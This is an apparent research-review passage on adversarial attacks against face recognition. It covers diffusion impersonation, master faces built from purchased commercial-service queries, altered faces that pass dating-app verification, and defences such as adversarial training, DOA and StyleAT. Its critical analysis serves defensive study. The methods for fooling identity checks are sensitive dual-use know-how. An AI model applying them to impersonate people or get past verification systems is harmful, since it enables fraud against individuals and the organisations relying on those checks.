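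These measures also cannot show whether people would still recognise the source, and the paper reports no test with human viewers. Ahmadieh and Karimian describe the jawline, eye shape and skin texture as moving towards the target's during training, and the text prompt also describes the target, so the results may partly be morphs, like A3GN's images.

### DiffAttack

A month later, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) presented a simpler version in *DiffAttack*. It has no mask, text loss or final blending, and the adapter trains for 45 steps instead of 65. They argue that editing the whole picture avoids visible seams around the face. The reported PSNR (24.5 dB) and SSIM (0.961) are both lower than Adv-TGD's. The paper's title calls this an evasion attack, but the tests measure impersonation.

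DiffAttack's average success rate is 84.86%, one percentage point below Adv-TGD's. Multiplying each of Adv-TGD's eight rates by 0.98785 gives the corresponding DiffAttack rate to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the two methods had been tested separately. With 1,000 pairs per collection, each rate should also correspond to a whole number of successes, but the 87.72% reported for IR152 on FFHQ would mean 877.2 successes. The paper offers no explanation, so its rates should not count as independent confirmation that the approach works.

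### Confidence scores and accepted matches

Commercial services usually return a confidence score, and the customer decides which score counts as a match. Huang (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, lists the thresholds that three services recommend for different false match rates:

| Service | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 61 | 69 | 75 |
| Tencent | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Face++ | 62.3 | 69.1 | 74.0 |

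Most diffusion papers report only scores. Ahmadieh and Karimian submitted 100 Adv-TGD pairs from each collection to Face++ and plotted the results. Wang et al. and Li et al. give average scores on Face++ and Aliyun. None of them reports how many images would have passed.

Methods with the same average score can have different success rates. Suppose two methods average 66, but one scores 66 on every image while the other scores 82 on half of its images and 50 on the rest. At the Face++ threshold of 62.3, the first method always succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. At 69.1, the first always fails and the second still succeeds half the time.

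Ahmadieh and Karimian show a few example images from DiffAttack with their Face++ scores. Two scores, 76.6 and 76.1, would pass the strictest recommended threshold. But so few examples don't establish a success rate, and an Adv-Diffusion image in the same comparison scored higher, at 78.4.

The services' stated false match rates may not hold for these photographs either. Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted 300 pairs of photographs of different people to Face++, and five pairs (1.7%) matched at the threshold documented as having a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. With so few matches, the confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 3.8%, but even the lower end is five times the documented rate. Huang checked another photo collection and found almost no false matches on any of the three services.

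### Accepted matches in the AdvFaceGAN tests

AdvFaceGAN is a GAN, and its tests give the success rates that the diffusion papers leave out. It works much like AdvFaces, but its main additions are a larger set of surrogates (eight in the final version) and a loss that keeps the altered face similar to both the source and the target.

The second requirement comes from an enrolment attack, like the one Deb and colleagues suggested for a border watch list. An employee submits an altered portrait to a workplace attendance system, and then both the employee and an outsider match it. The outsider shows the camera an unaltered face, so a check for a live person does not help. The attack requires a system that accepts uploaded portraits, and Huang suggests taking enrolment pictures live instead.

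Huang tested pairs made from ten source faces and 100 targets. The table gives the share of images that each service matched to the target, first at its 1-in-1,000 threshold and then at its 1-in-10,000 threshold.

| Method | Aliyun | Tencent | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFaceGAN | 93.5% → 79.3% | 88.2% → 76.5% | 95.3% → 89.8% |
| SiblingAttack | 94.7% → 82.0% | 92.7% → 85.2% | 96.1% → 92.0% |
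| AdvFaces | 45.6% → 21.6% | 59.2% → 41.1% | 79.9% → 60.0% |
| DiffAM | 3.7% → 0% | 30.5% → 11.5% | 31.5% → 14.1% |

SiblingAttack, a gradient method, beats AdvFaceGAN at ordinary impersonation on all three services, although the AdvFaceGAN paper's abstract claims superior rates for its own method. SiblingAttack also changes the image far more, with a structural similarity (SSIM) to the original of about 0.6, compared with 0.94 for AdvFaceGAN. AdvFaceGAN does better when the image has to match both the source and the target, succeeding in 58% to 68% of cases at the stricter threshold, compared with 17% to 52% for SiblingAttack. AdvFaceGAN works poorly when the source and target differ in gender or skin tone.

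DiffAM did far worse in Huang's test than in the Adv-TGD comparison, where it averaged 74.5%. Part of the reason may be that Huang used images of only 112 by 112 pixels, whereas DiffAM was originally tested on high-resolution portraits. Its altered images came out badly distorted in Huang's test. The result is a poor guide to how DiffAM would perform under its intended conditions, and it does not show that diffusion attacks in general fail on commercial services.

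The comparison also favours AdvFaceGAN because it was trained against eight surrogate networks, while the simpler gradient attacks used only ArcFace. In Huang's test on MobileFace, going from one surrogate to four raised AdvFaceGAN's success rate from 69% to 91%.

PeerJ's *Review History* for the article records similar doubts. One reviewer of the first version found the comparisons superficial and said the performance claims lacked rigorous experimental or statistical support. This reviewer also mistakenly called the article a meta-analysis, so some of the criticism may rest on a misreading. Another asked how Huang had obtained the results for competing methods, and where the attack fails. The revisions added running times, newer competing methods and an analysis of failures. After three rounds, both reviewers were satisfied and the journal accepted the article. The commercial results still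 have no confidence intervals, which would be wide because all the pairs share the same ten source faces.

### What a stricter threshold would do

Adv-TGD and DiffAttack count a match at thresholds meant to accept 1 in 100 pairs of strangers, a rate twenty times the EU border limit. Raising the threshold can only lower the success rate of a given set of images, by an amount that depends on how many of them score just above the old threshold, which neither paper reports.

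An attack's headline success rate is a poor guide to how it will perform at a stricter threshold. Suppose the similarity of an attack's images to the target is normally distributed, with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. About 91% of the images pass at IR152's usual threshold of 0.167, but only 58% pass at 0.28. If a second attack has an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.21, about 91% of its images also pass at 0.167, but 79% still pass at 0.28.

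The AdvFaceGAN tests show the same thing with real images. Making the threshold ten times stricter lowered AdvFaceGAN's success rate by 5 to 14 percentage points and that of AdvFaces by 18 to 24, while DiffAM lost more than half of its successes. Meeting the border limit would require tightening the threshold by more than a factor of ten.

As with AMT-GAN, some of the reported success would disappear even without a stricter standard. DiffAM's impersonation rate fell from 31.6% to 14.7% when Parlayıcı and colleagues reran it and corrected the thresholds. They could not reproduce the 75.8% in DiffAM's own paper. Preprocessing was a smaller problem for these generated images than for pixel noise, as a half-pixel shift lowered DiffAM's rate by only 1.2 points. Adv-TGD's changes are also mostly smooth, so they would probably survive alignment fairly well.

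Adv-TGD's identity loss stops increasing the similarity once it exceeds the surrogate's threshold by the chosen margin. An attacker who expects a strict system can raise the threshold in that formula to push the similarity higher, though the face would probably have to change more. Rescoring the existing images at a strict threshold would therefore underestimate how well such an attacker could do, but it would still be a better guide than the published rates.

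### Shielding photographs from recognition

Many of these methods, including TIP-IM, DiffAM and DiffAIM, were designed to protect privacy. A person who alters a portrait before posting it may stop strangers from finding their name with a face search. Wang and colleagues built Flux-Guard for people who already edit their pictures with AI, for example to change their hair colour or add lipstick. It edits the picture and adds the protection in one process.

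Flux-Guard uses FLUX.1, a relative of diffusion models that learns a straight path between noise and a picture. The program first turns the photograph into noise in 25 steps and stores some of the model's internal values. It then turns the noise back into a picture. The first few steps reuse the stored values to preserve the structure of the face, and the middle steps apply the requested edit inside a mask. In the last five steps, the program repeatedly adjusts the compressed picture so that three surrogates match it to a decoy identity.

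The strength of this push depends on p, a measure of how far the protected picture has drifted from an unprotected version:

w = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + exp(20 · (p − 0.3)))

The weight is 0.89 at p = 0.2 and 0.16 at p = 0.4, so the program alters the image less strongly once the changes become visible. Without this adjustment, the success rate on the unseen FaceNet fell from 62.9% to 46.5%.

At the usual 1-in-100 thresholds, protected pictures from CelebA-HQ matched the decoy in 86.5% of cases on average. Unaltered pictures also matched it in 10.4% of cases, and in 23.1% on MobileFace, so these thresholds were lenient too.

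Matching a decoy is also the wrong measure of privacy, because the picture may still match its owner. Zhou and colleagues found that most successful black-box impersonations still matched the owner. AdvFaceGAN produces such double matches on purpose, but they are failures for a person trying to hide. Flux-Guard's loss pulls the picture towards the decoy but has no term that pushes it away from the owner.

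In a second test, closer to a real face search, Wang and colleagues searched a gallery that held the decoys and another picture of each owner. The decoy came first in 58.5% of searches on average, but only 26.3% on FaceNet. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the owner came first in the rest.

Protection that seems to work in the laboratory can largely disappear on a commercial service. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a standard gradient attack that seemed to hide 72% of photographs when the test shrank the whole picture, but Face++ failed to match only 13% of them. Flux-Guard's average scores on Face++ and Aliyun measure similarity to the decoy, so they don't show how often those services fail to match a protected photograph to the real person.

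### Would the protection survive a retrained recogniser?

The owner of a face search engine can replace or retrain its recogniser at any time, but the alterations that protect a photograph can't be updated once the engine has copied it. Wang and colleagues tested Flux-Guard against blurring, JPEG compression and a diffusion model that tries to remove the alterations, and it kept a higher success rate than its competitors. They did not test it against a recogniser trained on protected pictures.

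*Protego* (2025), which describes another protection method, says that fine-tuning a recogniser on protected photographs may weaken the protection. It argues that the manual labelling this requires is impractical for a large search engine. That is plausible for anonymous pictures from across the web, but much less so for photographs on a named profile, where the name serves as a label.

A newer recogniser can identify people in protected pictures even if it has never seen such a picture before. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two dodging methods on three modern networks that had not been used to design the alterations. With realistic alignment and cropping, the standard gradient attack hid only 1.9% of photographs, and their own smoother attack hid 35.1%. When they included the alignment step in the optimisation, the rates rose to 47.3% and 83.9%. Protection can therefore work against newer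 networks if its designers account for realistic processing, but these tests did not cover diffusion-based methods or recognisers trained on protected faces.

Even a lasting alteration protects only the picture that carries it. *Unlearnable Faces* (2026) points out that a company can still train a recogniser on a person's other photographs. Somebody with years of unprotected portraits online would gain little from altering the next one.

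## Generated faces that match people they do not resemble

All the impersonation attacks above start from a photograph of the target, but a master face doesn't require one. It is a synthetic face designed to match many enrolled people at once, so an attacker can try it on an account without knowing whose it is. The idea comes from fingerprint research. Small phone sensors read only part of a finger, and researchers found they could construct partial prints that matched many users.

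### What chance alone achieves

A stranger who tries to log in as somebody else occasionally succeeds by accident. If the false match rate is f and the system allows k independent tries, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.001, this comes to 0.50% for five tries (1 − 0.999^5) and 2.96% for thirty (1 − 0.999^30). At rates this low, the result is only slightly below k · f. A 3% success rate after thirty tries is therefore about what chance would produce at this threshold, whereas 3% on the first try is thirty times the chance rate.

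Thirty photographs of the same stranger would match fewer people than the formula predicts, because their embeddings lie close together and match mostly the same people. An attacker can match more people than the formula predicts by choosing faces whose embeddings lie far apart, each in a crowded part of the space.

### Searching a generator for a master face

In *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks*, Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020) searched the latent space of StyleGAN, a face generator. Their program generates a batch of faces from random latent codes and uses a surrogate recogniser to compute each face's average similarity to the people in a photo collection. An evolutionary algorithm then proposes new codes close to those that scored well, and the cycle repeats. The search needs no gradients, and 1,000 rounds took less than a day on an ordinary computer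 without a graphics processor.

The best master face from a search on LFW matched 30% to 35% of the people in that collection's test sets. The match threshold was set at the equal error rate, where two strangers match 2% to 3% of the time, so the system was far more lenient than a border gate. The master face matched about ten times as often as a stranger's face would.

Success also depended heavily on the recogniser. Nguyen and colleagues tested two master faces on four recognisers and two photo collections, and four of the sixteen combinations succeeded. Three of those four used the same recogniser as the search, and the fourth used one whose training photographs overlapped with that recogniser's.

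A follow-up, *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021), counted an attack as successful if the master face matched more often than ordinary strangers did, by any margin. Faces built with a single recogniser and a single collection passed this easy test in 16 of 36 cases on the recogniser used in the search, but in only 3 of 72 on recognisers with a different architecture and different training data. Some master faces appeared to work on ArcFace, but the copy tested wrongly matched 12% to 14% of strangers on LFW. ArcFace normally does far better on these photographs, so the set-up was probably faulty.

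Nguyen and colleagues suggest that master faces exist because recognisers do not spread people evenly through the embedding space, and the search finds a crowded area. A network trained on few faces of some kind separates them poorly, so one face can match many of them. The master faces support this explanation, since the search produced faces of boys for a recogniser trained on celebrity photographs, which include few children, and faces of elderly men for two others. Master faces generally still matched when the team printed them or displayed them on a screen, although none of the systems had a detector for printed or on-screen faces.

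### Coverage of 40% to 60%

In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) optimised the number of people matched instead of the average similarity. They added a small network that learns during the search which latent codes are likely to do well, and used it to focus the search on them. To cover more people, they removed everyone the first face had matched, searched again for a second face, and repeated this until they had nine faces.

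| Recogniser | Threshold | One face, random search | One face, guided search | Nine faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | Dlib's recommended setting | 4.7% | 21.6% | 63.9% |
| FaceNet | False match rate of about 0.1% | 9.9% | 16.6% | 43.8% |
| SphereFace | False match rate of about 0.1% | 6.8% | 17.6% | 44.2% |

At a false match rate of 0.1%, one try would match 0.1% of people by chance and nine tries would match 0.9%. The single-face results are more reliable because Shmelkin and colleagues measured them on 1,711 people the search had not used. The nine-face results count the same 5,749 people the faces were optimised to match, so they overstate an attacker's likely success against other people. The paper gives no false match rate for Dlib, so its 63.9% cannot be compared with chance.

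The random search, which kept the best face from five runs of 26,400 evaluations each, found one that matched almost 10% of people on FaceNet. A recogniser with an average false match rate of 0.1% can therefore still have faces that match about a hundred times as often.

The team also tried working directly in Dlib's embedding space, where they found nine points that together lay close enough to match 92% of the people in LFW. But when they trained a network to turn those points into pictures, Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the nine, and the best picture matched about 2% of people. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) kept to the latent-space search and extended it to 3D face verification.

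### The objection that master faces do not transfer

Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, tested the master faces that both groups had published on six newer recognisers, including ArcFace and two versions of ElasticFace. They used three photo collections, including all of LFW. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a master face matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people on average, compared with 17% to 22% in the 2021 paper. The similarity scores were distributed almost exactly like those between ordinary strangers.

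The top of that range is doubtful because it comes from a set of results in which the master faces matched more people at a false match rate of 0.1% than at 1%. That is impossible, since the 0.1% threshold is stricter. Without that set, the highest figure is 0.20%, so the older master faces still perform poorly.

Both groups had used LFW in their searches, but the faces did no better on LFW than on the other two collections. Terhörst and colleagues concluded that the attacks depend on the particular recogniser more than on the people. They also noted that Shmelkin's team had never claimed its faces would work on other recognisers.

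The second argument from Terhörst and colleagues is theoretical. Even if a recogniser separated people perfectly, so that no two of them matched, a master face could still lie between several people and match them all. They calculated exactly how many it could match for embeddings of 3 to 10 numbers, then fitted formulas to the results and extrapolated. By these formulas, embeddings of 512 numbers with a typical threshold could separate about 10^106 people, and one master face could match a few million of them. They recommend using the formulas only for a rough idea of the magnitude.

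The conclusion holds for a perfect recogniser, but current ones are far from perfect. At a false match rate of 0.1%, an average face matches about eight million of the world's eight billion people. Real embeddings are therefore much more crowded than assumed, and an attacker needs to cover only the region real people occupy.

### Buying access to the same recogniser

In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) accept that the older master faces do no better than chance on modern systems. They argue that the attack works again if the attacker can study the recogniser itself, and that many attackers can, because many organisations rent face recognition from a commercial service.

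The attacker does not know who the enrolled person is or what threshold the system uses, and needs no picture of that person. The attacker gets 5, 10 or 30 tries and learns only whether each was accepted, not its similarity score. However, the attacker must know which service the target system uses and be able to buy the same service and get similarity scores from it for pairs of photographs. The names of a service's customers are often public, and the queries for the tests on Amazon's service cost about $100.

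Enough scores determine how the embeddings are arranged, apart from their orientation, much as a table of distances between cities determines a map. The orientation does not matter for finding areas where many embeddings lie close together. Paik and Hwang choose a few points that together lie close to as many faces as possible, then use another network to reconstruct a face for each point. The same approach failed for Shmelkin and colleagues in 2021, but methods for reconstructing faces have since improved.

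The table gives the share of LFW photographs that at least one of the attacker's faces matched, at a false match rate of 0.1%. "Random faces" are ordinary photographs of strangers. "Another model" means that the attacker built the master faces using a separate modern recogniser and never queried the one under attack.

| System tested | Tries | Random faces | Master faces from another model | Master faces using queries |
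|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.74% |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 3.09% | 7.90% | 12.13% |
| AdaFace | 5 | 0.47% | 0.88% | 1.43% |
| AdaFace | 30 | 2.77% | 7.46% | 7.24% |
| Amazon's service | 5 | 0.49% | 0.43% | 1.37% |
| Amazon's service | 30 | 2.92% | 3.69% | 5.22% |

The random faces match about as often as the formula predicts. With queries, the master faces match 1.8 to 5.3 times as often as the random ones in every case. The advantage is smaller on Amazon's service than on ElasticFace, which Paik and Hwang attribute to errors in converting the service's confidence scores to cosine similarities. They also skipped a final refinement step on Amazon's service to save money, so a better-funded attacker might do somewhat better.

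At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, five tries on Amazon's service succeeded for 0.14% of the LFW photographs, compared with 0.05% for random faces. With thirty tries, the rates were 0.82% and 0.29%. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 9.5 times, comes from ElasticFace at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. It is much less certain because the success rate was only 0.076%, which is at most about ten of LFW's 13,233 photographs.

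The results also have limited meaning for Amazon's real customers because the thresholds tested were below the service's default. On the service's scale of 0 to 100, the three false match rates corresponded to scores of 22.9, 45.0 and 68.7. The default is 80, and the paper reports no results at that threshold. At 68.7, thirty tries succeeded for only 0.11% of photographs in LFW and 0.15% in a second collection, and a higher threshold can only reduce those figures. Paik and Hwang used digital images in their tests and did not attack any deployed system.

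The risk is greater for a system that compares each visitor with everybody enrolled. If a set of master faces has a probability ρ of matching any one person, the probability of matching at least one of N people is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N, assuming their embeddings are independent. In a building with 1,000 employees, five tries and a threshold set for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, random faces (ρ = 0.049%) would get in 39% of the time and master faces (ρ = 0.143%) 76% of the time. The 39% success rate for random faces would make this threshold unsuitable for such a building even without master faces.

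Most of the master faces built for Amazon's service look like white men, yet they matched women and people of other ethnicities. Paik and Hwang attribute the faces' appearance to the reconstruction step, which relies on features from a web-scraped collection in which white men are probably overrepresented. The attack chooses points by their position in the embedding space, and the image only has to produce an embedding close enough to match.

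### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the attacker's access. Terhörst and colleagues tested faces built for old recognisers on new ones, while Paik and Hwang let the attacker query the recogniser under attack, so both results can be right. A customer of a commercial service has to assume that attackers can buy the same access, but an organisation with a private recogniser does not.

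Some of the improvement over the older attacks must come from a better search or a more modern surrogate, though, and not only from access. Master faces made with another model did about twice as well as chance on ElasticFace with five tries, and the older faces had failed on that recogniser. On AdaFace with thirty tries, the faces made with another model did slightly better than those that used queries. On Amazon's service, five such faces did no better than chance on LFW but about twice as well as chance on the second collection, so their value without queries is still unclear.

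Terhörst and colleagues also expected better recognisers to weaken master faces, and newer results support them. The crowded areas have shrunk considerably but have not disappeared. With full access to a modern recogniser, Paik and Hwang's thirty faces matched 11.8% of LFW photographs at a false match rate of 0.1%. In 2021, a single face matched 16.6% of people on FaceNet at about the same nominal rate.

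### Matching one person with a face of a different kind

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes how to generate a face that matches one known person but visibly differs from them in a chosen attribute, such as gender or race. Unlike a master face, such a face requires a photograph of the target and similarity scores for it.

The method relies on the geometry of the embedding space. Suppose the embeddings of women's faces fill a k-dimensional slice of a d-dimensional space. If a man's embedding points in a random direction, its squared cosine similarity to the closest point in that slice averages k/d, so the similarity itself is typically about √(k/d).

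Among vectors whose third number is zero, (2, 1, 0) is the closest in direction to the embedding (2, 1, 2). Their cosine similarity is 5/(3 · √5), or about 0.75, which is close to the typical value of √(2/3), or about 0.82, for a two-dimensional slice of a three-dimensional space. For a slice with k = 100 dimensions in a space with d = 512, the typical similarity is √(k/d), or about 0.44. Many recognisers accept two faces as the same person when their similarity is above about 0.34, so the slice of women's faces should contain a match for almost any man.

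The idea that faces with a shared attribute fill such a slice is a conjecture. Kim and colleagues tested it by finding the main directions in which the embeddings of, for example, women's faces vary. Pictures reconstructed from mixtures of those directions still looked like women. This is good evidence that the idea works in practice, but they go too far in calling the conjecture "indeed true".

For each target, the attack needs the similarity scores between the target's photograph and 100 fixed images. The attacker can request them all at once, since no query depends on an earlier answer. This makes the attack harder to spot than one that sends thousands of slightly different pictures. The attacker also needs the scores for all 4,950 pairs of fixed images, but collects these only once for each service and can reuse them for every target.

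The table shows how often Amazon's service accepted the generated face as the target. The first threshold is the default and the second is the one Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Each range covers the attributes the team tried.

| Photo collection | Score queries | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | No | 24–48% | 2–7% |
| LFW | Yes | 86–91% | 5–6% |
| FairFace | No | 0–0.01% | 0% |
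| FairFace | Yes | 91–94% | 12–14% |
| CelebA-HQ | No | 22–63% | 1–7% |
| CelebA-HQ | Yes | 92–99% | 9–41% |

The queries helped a lot at the default threshold, especially on FairFace, where the attack almost never worked without them. At 0.99 they hardly helped on LFW. The LFW and FairFace rates come from the more successful of two reconstruction networks. The other produced more detailed faces but succeeded only 67% to 84% of the time at the default threshold and at most 3% at the strict one.

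A generated face counted as a success only if an automatic classifier also assigned it the intended attribute. This check shows that the two faces differ in gender or race, but the paper reports no test of whether people would take them for different individuals.

By the same geometry, a higher threshold should make the attack harder. At a threshold τ, the attacker needs at least about dτ² fixed images. For d = 512 numbers, that is 60 images at a threshold of 0.34 and 128 at 0.5. Raising the threshold of an existing recogniser would reject too many genuine users, so Kim and colleagues trained a prototype from scratch for a higher threshold. The attack's success rate fell by more than 80% with the same number of queries.

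This method is more useful to someone who wants to pass a check as themselves while showing other people a different face than to someone who wants to impersonate a stranger. An impersonator who already has the stranger's photograph could submit that instead. Kim and colleagues tried the method on dating apps that compare a user's live face with their profile pictures. They generated profile pictures from their own selfies, in some cases with a different apparent gender, then took the live check themselves and received verification badges.

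## Defences for the recognition system

The operator of a face recognition system can retrain the recogniser, screen or clean each picture before the recogniser processes it, or control where the pictures come from. Each measure relies on assumptions about the attack, and an attacker who knows them can often evade it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network with altered pictures that carry the correct labels. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write its goal as

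min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ is the weights of the network f, x is a training photograph of person y, δ is the change to the photograph, and ε limits the size of that change. The loss L is high when the network gives the wrong answer. For each photograph, an inner search looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many gradient steps and trims the change whenever it exceeds the limit. An outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph. Training alternates between the two, so the search always attacks the latest version of the network.

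Suppose a network computes a person's score from two pixels as 4x₁ − x₂. A photograph with both pixels at 0.5 scores 1.5. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the change that lowers the score most produces (0.4, 0.6), which scores 1.0. Adversarial training raises the score of this altered photograph, whereas ordinary training would raise the score of the original.

The inner search is only approximate, so a stronger attack may find a change that training missed. But a network trained this way has no separate filter or detector to bypass, so a white-box attack on it is already an adaptive attack.

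### Why ordinary adversarial training missed the eyeglasses

Wu and colleagues tested the method against a digital version of the 2016 eyeglass attack. Their VGG network correctly identified ten celebrities in 98.9% of its test photographs. The frames covered 6.5% of the pixels, and the attack succeeded if the network output any wrong name.

The team first trained networks against changes to the whole picture of up to 4 or 8 levels per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. At a limit of 16, training made no progress. The most robust networks, trained with a limit of 8, recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered photographs and fewer than 40% of photographs with strong adversarial eyeglasses. Raising the limit in stages, from 4 up to 32, preserved more accuracy on unaltered photographs but gave much less protection.

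Randomised smoothing did even worse. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture (1,000 here) and returns the network's most common answer. Accuracy was below 20% even against fairly weak eyeglass attacks, and often close to zero against strong ones.

Both defences worked against the attacks they were designed for. When a 20-step attack changed every pixel by up to 8 levels, the undefended network classified no images correctly, while a network trained in stages on changes of up to 16 levels classified 73.6% correctly. Eyeglasses leave most of the face unchanged but can turn a frame pixel from black to white, a change of 255 levels, which neither defence had prepared the network for.

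### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues kept the same formula but changed what the inner search may do. In their defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), the search places one rectangle on the photograph and fills it with any colours. It has two steps:

1. The program slides a plain grey rectangle across the photograph, five pixels at a time, and keeps the position that raises the loss most.
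2. It fixes the rectangle there and uses PGD to choose the colours inside.

The rectangles covered about 10% of the picture. The first step runs the network once for every position, so the team also tried a faster version that uses the gradient to shortlist 30 positions. This version gave slightly less protection.

Networks trained on rectangles recognised far more of the faces with adversarial eyeglasses than the earlier defences did, even though eyeglass frames are not rectangular. Wu and colleagues only plotted these results, but they gave exact figures for square patches designed to make any face pass as one chosen person. The table shows the percentage of photographs each network still recognised correctly, by how much of the picture the patch covered.

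| Training | No patch | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial, whole picture | 94.2% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 28.9% | 23.5% | 19.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.8% | 62.0% | 36.3% | 33.8% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| DOA, 100 × 50 rectangle | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| DOA, 70 × 70 rectangle | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

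The two older defences did worse than no defence against the smallest patches. DOA still worked against patches one and a half times the size of its training rectangles, but failed when the patch size reached 25%. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the attack used the same pattern on every photograph instead of optimising one for each. It also included only ten people and no printed patches.

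### Attacks that change a person's appearance

DOA assumes that most of the face stays unchanged. An attack that makes somebody look older changes nearly the whole face, smoothly and in places by a lot, so it breaks both the limit on pixel changes and the limit on area. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call such edits semantic attacks in *STYLEAT*. They built an attack, BoundStyle, and used it to train a defence, StyleAT.

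BoundStyle uses the face generator StyleGAN3. The program first finds a latent code l from which the generator almost exactly reproduces the attacker's photograph, and fine-tunes the generator to improve the copy. It then looks for a change δ to the code that minimises

cos(F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(xₑ))), with ‖δ‖ ≤ β

G is the generator, C crops and aligns the face, F computes the embedding, and xₑ is the enrolled photograph of the same person. The search starts from a random δ and follows the gradient. Whenever δ grows longer than β, the program scales it back to length β. For example, if β is 3 and δ reaches a length of 4, the program multiplies δ by 0.75. β limits distance in the latent space, where a short move can age a face by years.

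Shapira and colleagues tested whether the attack works by changing appearance rather than by adding hidden noise. The most common changes made people look older or younger, altered the lighting and the nose, turned the head, or changed the width of the face. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine noise, raised accuracy under attack by at most 6 percentage points, compared with up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. DiffPrivate evidently adds fine noise along with its visible edits.

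The limit β is supposed to keep the person recognisable to people, but only partly does so. In one study, 181 volunteers correctly matched about 85% of unaltered pairs showing the same person. The table compares their results on altered pairs with those of an undefended ResNet recogniser on two photo collections.

| Limit β | Volunteers | ResNet, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
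| 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 34.6% |

At every limit, the network under attack matched more pairs than the volunteers did. The comparison is rough, since the volunteers saw a random mixture from both collections. Still, at β = 3 the volunteers answered two thirds of the time that the pictures showed different people, and it is debatable whether a recogniser should match such pictures. Shapira and colleagues describe this setting as a stress test.

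### How StyleAT uses the attack

StyleAT fine-tunes an existing recogniser on pairs of photographs of the same person. For each pair, the program prepares three versions of one photograph: the original, a BoundStyle edit, and the same edit with PGD noise of up to 24 levels added on top. It compares each version with the other photograph of that person and with the most similar stranger in the batch. The loss for each version is

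max(0, s_stranger − s_same + μ)

where the two s terms are similarities and μ is a margin. With a margin of 0.2, a similarity of 0.5 to the right person and 0.4 to the stranger gives a loss of 0.1. The loss reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.2. For ResNet, the total gives the original photograph a weight of 0.35, the edit 0.45 and the noisy edit 0.20.

A full BoundStyle attack takes 30 steps and about 8 seconds per picture, compared with 79 seconds for DiffPrivate. That is still too slow for training on 52,269 pairs, so StyleAT uses three steps. At β = 3, three steps cut the undefended ResNet's accuracy to 51% and thirty cut it to 40%, so the shorter attack still causes most of the accuracy loss.

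The noisy version is meant to counter attacks like DiffPrivate. It raised accuracy under the strongest DiffPrivate attack from 38.0% to 47.2%, but changed the BoundStyle results by only about a point in either direction.

### What StyleAT achieved

Shapira and colleagues attacked seven undefended networks. BoundStyle at β = 3 lowered their average accuracy from about 99% to 46% on LFW and 37% on VGG-Face, a collection of celebrity photographs. The strongest DiffPrivate attack lowered it to 35% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face.

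The team then retrained two of the seven, ResNet and RepVGG, and tested them on 216 same-person pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, with a threshold set for a false match rate of 1%. The table shows the share of pairs that still matched after a white-box attacker altered one photograph in each. The DiffPrivate columns use that attack's own limits, 4 and 6.

| Network and photographs | Defence | No attack | BoundStyle, β = 2 | BoundStyle, β = 3 | DiffPrivate, 4 | DiffPrivate, 6 |
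|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | None | 99.1% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 71.8% | 33.8% |
| | DOA | 99.1% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| | StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 47.2% |
| RepVGG, LFW | None | 99.1% | 69.4% | 40.5% | 72.7% | 38.0% |
| | DOA | 99.5% | 72.7% | 34.5% | 89.4% | 43.1% |
| | StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.7% | 54.3% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | None | 100% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 17.4% |
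| | DOA | 99.4% | 55.8% | 28.9% | 38.1% | 16.1% |
| | StyleAT | 100% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% | 18.1% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | None | 100% | 60.3% | 32.0% | 32.3% | 17.4% |
| | DOA | 98.7% | 57.0% | 27.6% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| | StyleAT | 99.4% | 69.9% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 20.6% |

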